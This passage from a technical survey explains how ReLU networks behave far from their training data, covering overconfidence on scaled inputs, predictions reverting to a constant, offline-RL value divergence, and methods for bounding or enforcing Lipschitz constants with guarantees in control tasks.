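To extrapolate a piecewise linear target correctly, a network also needs all the target's kinks to be inside the training range. *Exactness at Inference* gives the example of a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent it exactly, but one trained on three of the teeth has no information about the other 47. The function |x| has a single kink, and a network trained on an interval around zero extrapolates it almost without error.

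Covering every direction is hard with high-dimensional data such as photographs, which leave most directions empty. Xu and colleagues make a related point about misleading correlations. If the training images show camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate incorrectly.

Building the nonlinear part of the task into the architecture can avoid this problem. For example, an algorithm can find shortest paths in a road network by repeatedly adding the length of a road to a known distance and taking the smallest result. If the architecture computes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. With suitable designs of this kind, Xu and colleagues obtained good predictions on graphs with sizes and edge lengths absent from training.

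### Scaling an input up creates false confidence

A classifier's scores can keep changing linearly even on inputs that belong to none of its classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input x, multiplying x by a large enough number brings the softmax probability of some class as close to 1 as desired.

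The proof starts from the fact that a ray from the origin eventually stays in one linear region. There, the score of class k at the scaled input αx is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k

where v_k is the gradient of the score and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest v_k·x gains on every other class at a constant rate. The softmax depends on the exponentials of these gaps, so its probability tends to 1.

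Even a gentle slope leads to this result. Suppose one of ten class scores rises by 0.05 per unit of distance while the other nine stay at zero.

| Distance | Gap between scores | Probability of the leading class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 100 | 5 | 94% |
| 200 | 10 | 99.96% |

Dividing the slope by ten only moves each of these probabilities ten times further out. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all scores by a fixed number, so it can't remove the effect either.

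The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same gradient within a linear region. If the two leading classes did, the gap between them would stop growing and neither probability would reach 1. Hein and colleagues consider such ties very unlikely in a normally trained network. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values in images have a maximum.

They tested image classifiers by scaling up images of uniform random noise until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. They then clipped the pixel values to the allowed range and checked whether confidence was still above 95%. SVHN, one of their datasets, contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

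| Training set | Median scaling factor, ordinary training | Still above 95% after cutting back | Median scaling factor, noise training | Still above 95% after cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

So false confidence also occurs on permissible images, although unusual ones. A factor of 28 pushes about 96% of the values in a noise image to the maximum, leaving it almost white.

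For noise training, Hein and colleagues added noise images to each batch and trained the network to lower its highest confidence within a small neighbourhood of each one. This reduced confidence on noise to nearly the uniform level, but reduced it much less on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. For example, a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 76% with or without noise training.

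A radial basis function (RBF) network doesn't have this problem. It computes each class's score as a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each training example xᵢ. Far from the data, all these terms approach zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues derive a distance beyond which the probabilities are within a chosen tolerance of equal. For example, suppose there are ten classes, γ = 1, and the absolute differences between any two classes' weights sum to at most 100. Then every probability is between 9% and 11% when the nearest training example is at least 2.64 units away.

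### Unfamiliar images pull predictions towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as high-dimensional inputs become less like the training data, predictions often approach a constant instead of growing more extreme. This constant is the prediction that gives the lowest training loss when the network has to ignore its input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training set, and for squared error, it is the average target.

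They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on changes such as blur, corruption and a switch from photographs to sketches. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The better this classifier did, the closer the models' predictions generally were to the constant.

The pattern held with cross-entropy loss for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and a Gaussian loss for predicting both an average and a spread. In the Gaussian case, the predicted spread rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking to zero.

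The evidence from text is weaker. It comes from a single set of Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the change larger. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the constant.

The retreat to a constant probably happens because the signal fades as it passes through the network. In the later layers, unfamiliar images produced smaller features, and a larger share of those features lay in directions that the next layer barely responds to. The biases, which don't depend on the input, then dominated the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant prediction.

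Kang and colleagues' theory covers deep two-class ReLU networks without biases, trained with infinitely small steps. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, each layer's weight matrix responds almost only to a single direction. If such a layer multiplies features in that direction by 3, a feature vector of length 1 comes out with length 3 if it is aligned with that direction, 0.52 if it is 80 degrees away, and zero if it is at a right angle. Their evidence that unfamiliar inputs fall outside the favoured direction comes from measurements, not a proof.

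To explain the constant, they add a bias to the final layer and show that this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples with the smallest margin. The bias gives the best constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set. If 90% of all labels are positive but the smallest-margin examples are evenly split, the bias is zero, while the best constant for the loss they use is 1.1.

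### Choosing the constant in advance

If predictions retreat to a constant, a designer can choose a loss for which that constant leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues set a reward of +1 for a correct answer on CIFAR-10, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a model to predict the reward of each option and picked the option with the highest prediction.

With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class is right 10% of the time, so the best constant prediction for each class is

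0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The constant for abstaining is 0, so a model that falls back on these values abstains. If the prediction for the leading class moves from 1 towards −3.5 while the prediction for abstaining stays at 0, the model starts abstaining only 22% of the way there.

On unfamiliar images, an ordinary classifier reverts to equal class probabilities but still predicts a class, because its training labels didn't include abstaining. It and the reward model earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward model's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The ordinary classifier could also abstain when its confidence is below 80%, the break-even point for these rewards, but this works only if its probabilities are accurate on unfamiliar images.

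Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial changes to MNIST digits made the features larger and moved predictions away from the constant. A model that estimated age from faces moved toward the constant when the images were blurred, but not when random pixels were corrupted. With corrupted pixels it predicted higher ages, perhaps because the rough texture looked like wrinkles. So an unfamiliar input can strengthen the features a network detects, and the prediction then need not move toward the constant.

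### How both results can be true

Hein and colleagues changed the length of the input, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed its content. For a bias-free ReLU network, f(tx) = t f(x) for t > 0, so length and content have separate effects. Suppose a familiar image gives a gap of 10 between the scores of two classes, and an unfamiliar image of the same length gives a gap of 1. The network's confidence is 99.995% on the familiar image and 73% on the unfamiliar one. Multiplying the unfamiliar image by 10 raises its gap to 10 and the network's confidence to 99.995%.

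In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) make the same distinction and argue that two-dimensional illustrations are misleading, because with only two input features the easiest way to make an unusual point is to scale up a training example. In image recognition, unfamiliar inputs usually have ordinary pixel values but unusual content.

They tested this with a convolutional network trained on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black and white pixels. They drew more than 100 million of the 2⁸¹ possible images at random and looked at those the network classified with the highest confidence. All of these were noisy but had features that resembled digits. The network had not responded to most of the random patterns, only to the few that happened to resemble digits.

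However, predictions usually move only part of the way towards a constant. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier whose average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 83% on noise. The best constant prediction would have a confidence of 10%.

A network can be steep in places even if its predictions are close to a constant. Similar outputs at two inputs limit the average slope along the line between them, but the slope can still be steep over short distances or in other directions. On noise images, the ordinary MNIST classifier had an average confidence of only 46%. Hein and colleagues searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel that would increase this confidence, and raised it to almost 100% with images that still didn't look like digits. A change of 0.3 in all 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 8.4, so the slope need not have been extreme,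 but the function was clearly not constant around the noise.

### When a network reacts too little

Low sensitivity can itself cause failures. If a network maps an unfamiliar input and a familiar one to the same features, anything computed from those features will be the same for both.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how often this happens in ResNet18 classifiers. They trained on one of five image datasets at a time and used the uncertainty of the softmax probabilities to detect images from the other four. They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%.

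The average was 88.4%. Using the density of training examples in the space of final-layer features instead raised it to 92.6%. Pearce and colleagues attribute this 4.2-point gain mainly to unfamiliar images that the softmax had classified too confidently, and the remaining 7.4-point shortfall to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. The 7.4-point figure may be too high, because it depends on their density estimate being accurate. Still, it suggests that excessive growth of the scores was not the main problem in these tests.

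With a network pretrained on ImageNet, the density method scored close to 100%. The datasets in that comparison were also different, ranging from satellite pictures to photographs of flowers, so pretraining may not be the only reason for the high score.

*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) describes a similar failure in flow models. These models start with random noise and move it step by step to an output, such as a weather forecast. A network computes the velocity v(c) of each step from a condition c, such as the current weather, and training makes the paths nearly straight. A bent path could in principle signal an invalid condition, but if the velocity changes little between a valid condition and a nearby invalid one, both paths are straight.

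Tsakonas and colleagues quantify this with the squared difference between v(c) and the velocity u of a straight path. If v has Lipschitz constant K with respect to c and its length never exceeds M, then for another condition c′

|‖v(c′) − u‖² − ‖v(c) − u‖²| ≤ 2K(M + ‖u‖)‖c′ − c‖

With K = 0.1 and M = ‖u‖ = 1, an invalid condition 0.05 away from a valid one can raise the squared difference by at most 0.02, too little to notice in a noisy measurement.

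This explains only failures close to the valid conditions, because the limit grows with distance. The explanation also holds only if K is small. Tsakonas and colleagues infer that it is from the general tendency of networks to learn smooth functions, but Khromov and Singh found that training can greatly increase sensitivity.

Their remedy is to deliberately make the network more sensitive. During training, they search for invalid conditions just outside the valid ones and penalise the network unless its paths there change speed or direction, which raises the Lipschitz constant at the edge of the data. In tests on artificial data, image style transfer and temperature forecasts, the changed paths revealed invalid conditions without making valid predictions noticeably worse.

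A plausible wrong answer can be more harmful than an absurd one. *Exactness at Inference* points out that a constant in the middle of the normal range arouses less suspicion than a value that rises steeply. Tsakonas and colleagues cite the weather model FourCastNet, which predicted mild conditions instead of category 5 tropical cyclones when its training data contained no cyclones of categories 3 to 5.

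### Limits on sensitivity from both sides

A network can detect unfamiliar inputs by distance only if its features keep different inputs apart. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, therefore require a lower limit on sensitivity as well as an upper one. For the features h(x) and any two inputs x and y,

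L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖, with 0 < L₁ < 1 < L₂

The upper limit keeps small, irrelevant changes from having a large effect, and the lower limit preserves real differences. An ordinary classifier bases its confidence on how far the features are from the decision boundary, so it can assign high confidence to a strange input whose features are far from that boundary. SNGP's final layer is instead a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as the features move away from those of the training examples.

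The limits come from residual layers, which add a function r(x) to their input x. If r has a Lipschitz constant of at most c < 1, each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. SNGP keeps c small by limiting the largest singular value of the weights.

With c = 0.5 and ten layers, L₁ is about 0.001 and L₂ about 58. An unfamiliar input might then have to be roughly 3,100 units from every training example before its similarity to all of them, exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖²/2), is sure to fall below 1%. The lower limit prevents different inputs from having identical representations, but on its own it's a very weak guarantee. It also concerns the distance between vectors, which may not match differences in meaning.

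In practice, SNGP did better than this calculation suggests. On image classification and on recognising what chatbot users want, it was competitive with groups of independently trained networks and better than the other single-network methods that Liu and colleagues tested. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) describes another approach, DUQ, which penalises slopes that are too small or too large and classifies inputs by their distance to the centre of each class.

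### Bounded predictions can help without being right

Layer normalisation keeps predictions from growing but does not set a lower limit on sensitivity. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural measure of proteins from nine features, using proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms, and tested them on larger proteins. On the larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance, and the network without it explained 31%. On proteins in the training range, the figures were about 60% and 58%.

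The network without layer normalisation made more extreme predictions on the large proteins, which accounts for much of the difference. But every network's error tended to grow with surface area. Ziomek and colleagues note that bounded predictions would be a disadvantage if the true trend continued in a straight line.

### When a network trains on its own extrapolations

In the examples so far, training is over before the network extrapolates. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to choose actions that earn rewards, extrapolated predictions can become targets for further training. Q-learning trains a network Q to predict the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation. Its target is

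reward now + γ × (highest predicted value among the next actions)

where the discount γ is slightly below 1. If the program learns from a fixed set of recorded data, the action with the highest predicted value may be one that never appears in the data, and no observation corrects its value.

Suppose Q(x) = wx, the only recorded input is x = 1, and the program's preferred next action corresponds to x = 2. The reward is always zero, so the correct values are all zero. If w starts at 1 and γ = 0.9, the prediction at x = 1 is 1, but the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training raises w to close the gap, but this raises the target by more than it raises the prediction. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 and the predicted value at x = 2 is about 4,400.

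Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this self-excitation and derive a general condition for it. For a recorded input x and a preferred next input x*, a small training step of size η changes the gap δ between target and prediction to

δ × [1 + η(γ k(x*, x) − k(x, x))]

Here k(x*, x) measures how much an update at x changes the prediction at x*. The gap grows if γ k(x*, x) is larger than k(x, x). In the example, k(x*, x) is 2 and k(x, x) is 1, which gives the factor of 1.08. With many recorded inputs, the brackets contain a matrix, and the predictions diverge if one of its eigenvalues corresponds to growth.

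Linear growth makes this condition easy to meet. In a wide ReLU network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that an update at (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as it changed the prediction at the updated point. Because such networks tend to give high values to extreme inputs, the preferred actions also moved to the edge of the allowed range.

The analysis assumes that the preferred actions and the pattern of kernel values have settled, which Yue and colleagues observed in their tasks but could not explain. Under this assumption, the inverse of a two-layer network's predicted value should fall linearly with training steps, which let them predict when training would fail. They fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 and predicted a collapse at step 605, and the network failed at that step.

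Adding layer normalisation largely stopped the loop. An update then had the most effect at the updated point and less farther away. In a test on a simulated walking robot, layer normalisation kept the predictions stable, while weight decay and dropout made little difference.

Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. With only 1% of the recorded steps, it raised the total score over nine movement tasks from about 50 to 300 for one standard method, and from 70 to 228 for another. With all the data, it hardly changed the scores.

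## Guarantees for regions without data

A trained network's weights determine its slope at every input, so anyone who has the weights can calculate an upper limit on the slope, even in regions without training data. The fastest methods take a fraction of a second but can greatly overestimate the slope. Exact methods can take hours on a network of a few dozen units. Designers can also build a network so that its slope never exceeds a chosen limit. Both approaches limit only how much the network's output can vary. A guarantee of accuracy also requires an assumption about the true function.

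### Bounding a small network by hand

Take again the three-unit network

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + 3·max(0, x − 2)

and suppose that all its training examples lie below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 3 its slopes are 1, −1 and 2, so its Lipschitz constant there is 2. A large network has far too many pieces to list like this, so practical methods use less information. The product bound uses only the size of each layer's weights and gives about 6.5.

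A better method is to work out which units can be on. Between 0.5 and 3, the first unit is always on and contributes 1 to the slope. The second may be on or off, so it contributes between −2 and 0, and the third contributes between 0 and 3. The slope therefore lies between 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 and 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, so the limit is 4. This is still too high, because a slope of 4 would require the third unit to be on while the second is off, and no input produces that combination.

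Splitting the interval at x = 1 solves the problem. From 0.5 to 1, only the first unit is on, and the slope is 1. From 1 to 3, the first two are on and only the third is uncertain, so the slope lies between −1 and 2. The limit is now 2, which is exact. An interval that starts at 2 needs no splitting, even if it extends to a million, because every unit stays on. The difficulty of the calculation depends on how many units change state within the interval, not on distance alone.

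For deeper networks, *ExLipBaB* describes a recursive version that calculates the Jacobian exactly up to the first layer with an uncertain unit. After that, it replaces each entry of the Jacobian with an interval of possible values and multiplies these intervals by the weights of the next layer. An uncertain ReLU unit multiplies its row by a value between 0 and 1. Finally, the method takes the largest absolute value in each interval, and the norm of the resulting matrix is an upper bound on the slope. The bound gets looser with depth because the method picks the worst case for each entry separately.

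The product bound is even looser, but it is easy to calculate for very large networks. The gap of about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, mentioned earlier, comes mostly from depth, since overestimating by a factor of 6 in each of 50 layers compounds to about 10³⁹. Khromov and Singh found that the product bound was already about 10²⁷ before training. A standard vision transformer has no product bound because its attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

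### Replacing each unit with an inequality

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, a method that lies between the product bound and an exact search. When the input of a ReLU unit changes by Δz, its output changes in the same direction and by no more than Δz. If Δa is the change in output, then

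Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0

This holds for any two inputs, near the data or far from it. LipSDP keeps this inequality for each unit and discards everything else about the unit. It then looks for the smallest number ρ for which some non-negative multipliers λᵢ satisfy

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ Σ λᵢ Δaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ)

for all conceivable changes. In the actual network every term on the right is at least zero, so the output never changes by more than √ρ times the change in input. Finding ρ is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software can solve reliably. For the three-unit network, the best multipliers are 8, 16 and 24 and the smallest ρ is 16, so the limit is 4 over the whole input space.

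Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units took about 12 minutes. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 50,000 units, in 500 layers, in about the same time, but only by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

They also proposed a tighter version with an extra inequality for each pair of units:

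(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ)(Δaᵢ − Δaⱼ) ≥ (Δaᵢ − Δaⱼ)²

This inequality is false in general. If both inputs rise by 1 while unit i is on and unit j is off, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) has slope 1 between 0 and 1, but the tighter version allows limits on its slope that are arbitrarily close to zero.

*ExLipBaB* reports this error on two networks. On one trained to predict wine quality, the tighter version returned 1.30, but the exact constant is 1.74. On one for bicycle rentals, it returned 5,895 instead of 10,802. The version without the pairwise inequalities is valid, and it gave an upper bound of 1.84 for the wine network.

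### Exact search

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and both of the methods below take exponential time in the worst case. They are still useful for small networks and for checking how loose the bounds that are faster to compute are.

Jordan and Dimakis developed an exact method, LipMIP, that gives each unit a variable equal to 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Linear inequalities tie these variables to the input and the gradient, and optimization software searches for the largest gradient norm in a chosen region. Jordan and Dimakis compared LipMIP with other methods on networks with 60 hidden units that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and on networks with 70 hidden units trained on synthetic data. The table gives each method's average running time and average error relative to the exact constant.

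| Method | Digits: time | Digits: error | Synthetic: time | Synthetic: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | 0.3 s | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |
| Exact search (LipMIP) | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |
| LipMIP with fractional on/off variables | 0.2 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| Recursive bound (FastLip) | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| Semidefinite program (LipSDP) | 21 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
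| Product bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP and the product bound because they cover all inputs and start from Euclidean distance. The other methods cover only a limited region, such as images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1.

Sampling greatly underestimated the true maximum, even in these limited regions. It worked well in Khromov and Singh's two-dimensional example, but a million points cover a square far more densely than a space with 10 or 784 dimensions. Sampled values are useful evidence but can't replace an upper bound.

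In a separate experiment on synthetic data, Jordan and Dimakis found that a penalty on squared weights raised the exact Lipschitz constant compared with no penalty. Training on adversarial examples lowered it the most. Favoring small weights therefore doesn't always make a network less sensitive to its input, at least in deep networks trained in the ordinary way.

*ExLipBaB* computes the exact Lipschitz constant by repeatedly splitting the region, much like the hand calculation. It starts with a recursive upper bound for the whole region, then splits whichever part has the highest bound according to whether one uncertain unit is on or off. It discards any part whose upper bound is below a slope already found elsewhere. If stopped early, it still returns valid upper and lower bounds.

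| Task of the ReLU network | Hidden units | Product bound | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of an abalone | 16 + 16 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 21 s |
| Quality of a wine | 12 + 12 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 37 s |
| Bicycle rentals | 20 + 16 + 8 | 30,848 | 10,802 | 11 hours |

These constants hold over the entire input space, so the wine network's slope is at most 1.74 even a million units from its training data. On a version of that network twice as wide, the method had not finished after 12 hours.

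It did finish on a network of the same size whose units sort pairs of values instead of applying ReLU. The exact constants for boxes of increasing size show how the maximum slope depends on the region.

| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| Unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

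The maximum steepness rises by about a quarter and then stops, because no piece of the function outside the box from −1 to 1 is steeper than the steepest piece inside it. How far that box extends past the training data depends on how the inputs are scaled.

### Networks built to obey a limit

Designers can avoid these calculations by constraining every layer during training. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, describe three ways to do this. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. An orthogonal layer keeps all its singular values at 1. A sandwich layer has a weight matrix on each side of its units and constrains the two together, which restricts each matrix less. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of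 at most 1, so does the whole network, and multiplying the output by γ changes this bound to γ.

Dividing the whole matrix to bring its largest singular value down to a limit also shrinks the values that were already below it. With a limit of 1, singular values of 4 and 0.4 become 1 and 0.1. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* therefore introduces a cap that lowers only the values above the limit, which would leave approximately 1 and 0.4.

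Constraining each layer separately also excludes some functions whose Lipschitz constants are well within the limit. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the simplest ReLU network for it is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its layers have weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), each with norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Earlier work cited in *ExLipBaB* proved that no ReLU network with a product bound below 2 can learn |x|. Twenty unconstrained ReLU networks trained on |x| had an average exact Lipschitz constant of 1.15 but an average product bound of 3.12.

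Units that sort pairs of values don't have this problem. To compute |x|, for example, the first layer can output x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting them gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turns these into |x|. Both layers have norm 1 and sorting never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product bound is exactly 1.

How much a Lipschitz constraint reduces accuracy depends on the network and the task. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* compares two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Despite this 500-fold difference, both classified about 45% of images correctly, and the one with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack. However, 45% is low for CIFAR-10, where convolutional networks do much better.

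Transformers are harder to constrain, partly because of their skip connections. A block that outputs x + g(x) can double a difference even if g has a constant of 1, so twelve such blocks can enlarge it 4,096 times. The same work replaces the sum with a weighted average,

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·g(x)

where N is the number of layers. The average has a constant of at most 1 if g does, whatever the depth. But attention is only this insensitive when its input vectors are small, and keeping them small requires strict limits on the weights.

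The 145-million-parameter model described earlier had an upper bound below 10 on its Lipschitz constant only when each layer's weight norm was at most 1. Allowing norms of up to 8 raised its accuracy from 21% to 36.5%, but raised the bound to 10¹¹⁰. Matching the ordinary baseline's accuracy required norms of up to 16 and four times as much training text, and the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant of that version is probably far lower, since its largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. A small transformer with a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy.

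These limits cover every text the model can receive, familiar or not, because the method also caps the size of the token embeddings.

### What a limit guarantees on its own

Suppose a classifier has Lipschitz constant L and its highest score at an input exceeds every other score by at least m. Fazlyab and colleagues show that its answer can't change within a distance of

m / (√2·L)

With m = 3 and L = 10, this distance is 0.21. The guarantee holds at an unfamiliar input as well as at a training example, but if the answer there is wrong, it is guaranteed to stay wrong for all inputs within 0.21.

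L means little unless the scale of the scores is also known. Dividing all scores by ten lowers L from 10 to 1 and m from 3 to 0.3, but it doesn't change the guaranteed distance or any of the network's predictions.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use limits on a network's Lipschitz constant to protect conformal prediction sets against small changes to the input. Conformal prediction scores each possible label, with higher scores for worse fits, and keeps the labels that score below a threshold. It uses separate calibration examples to set the threshold so that the kept labels include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An attacker who changes the input slightly might push the true label's score above the threshold, which would remove that label from the set.

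A Lipschitz constant limits how much the score can change when the input changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, the score has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and an attacker can move the input by 0.1. The attack can then change the score by at most 0.2. A label that scores 0.75 after the attack might have scored as low as 0.55 before it, which is below the threshold, so the method keeps the label. Massena and colleagues applied this method to ImageNet with almost no extra computation.

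The guarantee requires that the original inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples and that an attack leaves the true label unchanged. It therefore covers small changes to familiar kinds of input but not new kinds of input, even though the network's Lipschitz bound holds there too.

### When something is known about the true function

In some control problems, the correct behaviour follows from known equations, so a limit on the slope can help prove that a network is right between its training examples. Wei and colleagues train one network to steer a system and another to compute a quantity that should fall steadily as the system approaches its target state. They know the system's equations and the maximum size of any disturbance, so they can express this requirement as an inequality and check it over a whole region.

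Suppose the inequality requires an expression to stay below zero. If the expression is −0.5 at the centre of a small cell and its slope is at most 4, it is negative at every point less than 0.125 from the centre. The computer splits the region into cells until each one passes this check. Wei and colleagues also use limits on second and third derivatives, which follow from the constrained layers and let larger cells pass. They tested the method in simulations of six systems, including a robot arm and a two-dimensional quadrotor (a drone with four rotors).

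More often the equations are unknown, and the network itself is the model of the system. Knuth and colleagues then rely on the Lipschitz constant L of the model's error. They draw a ball of radius r around each training example and treat the union of the balls as the trusted region. If the largest training error is e, the distance bound from the previous section limits the error in that region to

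ε = L·r + e

A robot may therefore end up as far as ε from the state it aims for. To be sure it stays in the trusted region, the planner only uses points within r − ε of a training example. With L = 0.2, e = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the error limit is 0.07, and the planner can use points up to 0.03 from an example. If L is 1 or more, ε grows at least as fast as r, so no radius works.

To estimate L, Knuth and colleagues sample many pairs of points, record the steepest change in error, and repeat this to infer the maximum statistically. They need three such constants and set the confidence for each at 97.5%, which gives about 93% for the whole plan. The confidence level is strictly valid only as the number of sampled pairs goes to infinity.

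In a two-dimensional test with an error limit of 0.215, the robot never strayed more than 0.199 from its planned path. A planner that ignored the trusted region had an average maximum error of 8.7. A simulated quadrotor avoided every obstacle in 500 plans. The guarantees apply to gaps between examples, because the samples used to estimate the Lipschitz constant L come from the same region as the plans.

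*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that extends from small training graphs to graphs of any size. The networks pass information along the edges of a graph to learn tasks such as finding shortest paths. Training adds a penalty whenever the limit on the network's slope, calculated from its weights, exceeds B, a known limit on the slope of the correct answer.

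If every possible input lies within r of some training example, and neither the network nor the true function has a slope above B, the network's error on any input is at most 2Br plus its error on the nearest training example.

A finite training set can cover graphs of unlimited size under the distances that Wittig and colleagues use. One of these compares the trees of neighbours from which the network collects information, so a vertex in a huge graph can be close to a vertex in a small one. By this measure, the large graphs are not far from the training data.

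The theorem has demanding conditions. The training graphs must cover the whole space, and the target function must have a known Lipschitz bound. Some network of the chosen type must also approximate that function closely while its calculated Lipschitz bound stays at or below B. As the example of |x| shows, a loose calculation can violate this condition even when the network's true slope is small enough. The average training loss must also be tiny, since an average of 0.001 over 1,000 examples still allows an error of 1 on one of them.

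### The best constant can change with the conditions

Statements about the true function are harder to justify for a drone in turbulent air. In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the forces that disturb a landing drone when its downdraught bounces off the ground. A conventional observer, which infers disturbances from the drone's measured motion, corrects the network's errors.

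The Lipschitz constant affects stability because the network's prediction changes the thrust, the thrust changes the motion, and the motion is part of the network's next input. A network with a larger constant can amplify errors more around this loop. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the control settings are strong enough relative to the constant, the tracking error eventually stays below some fixed limit, though that limit may not be small. Their proof assumes that the true disturbance changes at a limited rate.

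They trained networks with four limits for landings on flat ground, then placed a slope near the landing zone. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the height error over five landings, with the observer alone for comparison.

| Limit on the network's constant | Flat ground, as in training | With the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 ± 2.42 cm | 1.69 ± 2.01 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.71 ± 0.11 cm | 0.63 ± 0.12 cm |
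| 1.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 cm | 1.53 ± 2.07 cm |
| 2.0 | 1.43 ± 2.11 cm | 2.59 ± 2.49 cm |
| No network | 1.84 ± 1.89 cm | 0.66 ± 0.10 cm |

A limit of 1.0 was best on flat ground and 0.5 was best with the slope, which suggests that tuning the constant on familiar conditions may give too high a value for unfamiliar ones. But with only five landings and standard deviations above 2 cm, one or two bad landings could account for much of the difference. A lower limit isn't always safer, since 0.2 did worse than 0.5 in both settings.

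With the slope, the best network was only 0.03 cm more accurate than no network. The lower Lipschitz constant seems only to have stopped the network's outdated predictions from reducing accuracy.

Fast figure-eights close to the ground were a much larger departure from the training conditions. On these flights, adding the network with a limit of 1.0 to the observer raised the drone's average error from 1.91 cm to 4.09 cm. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the network on 30 seconds of data from the new flights, and the error fell to 0.89 cm.
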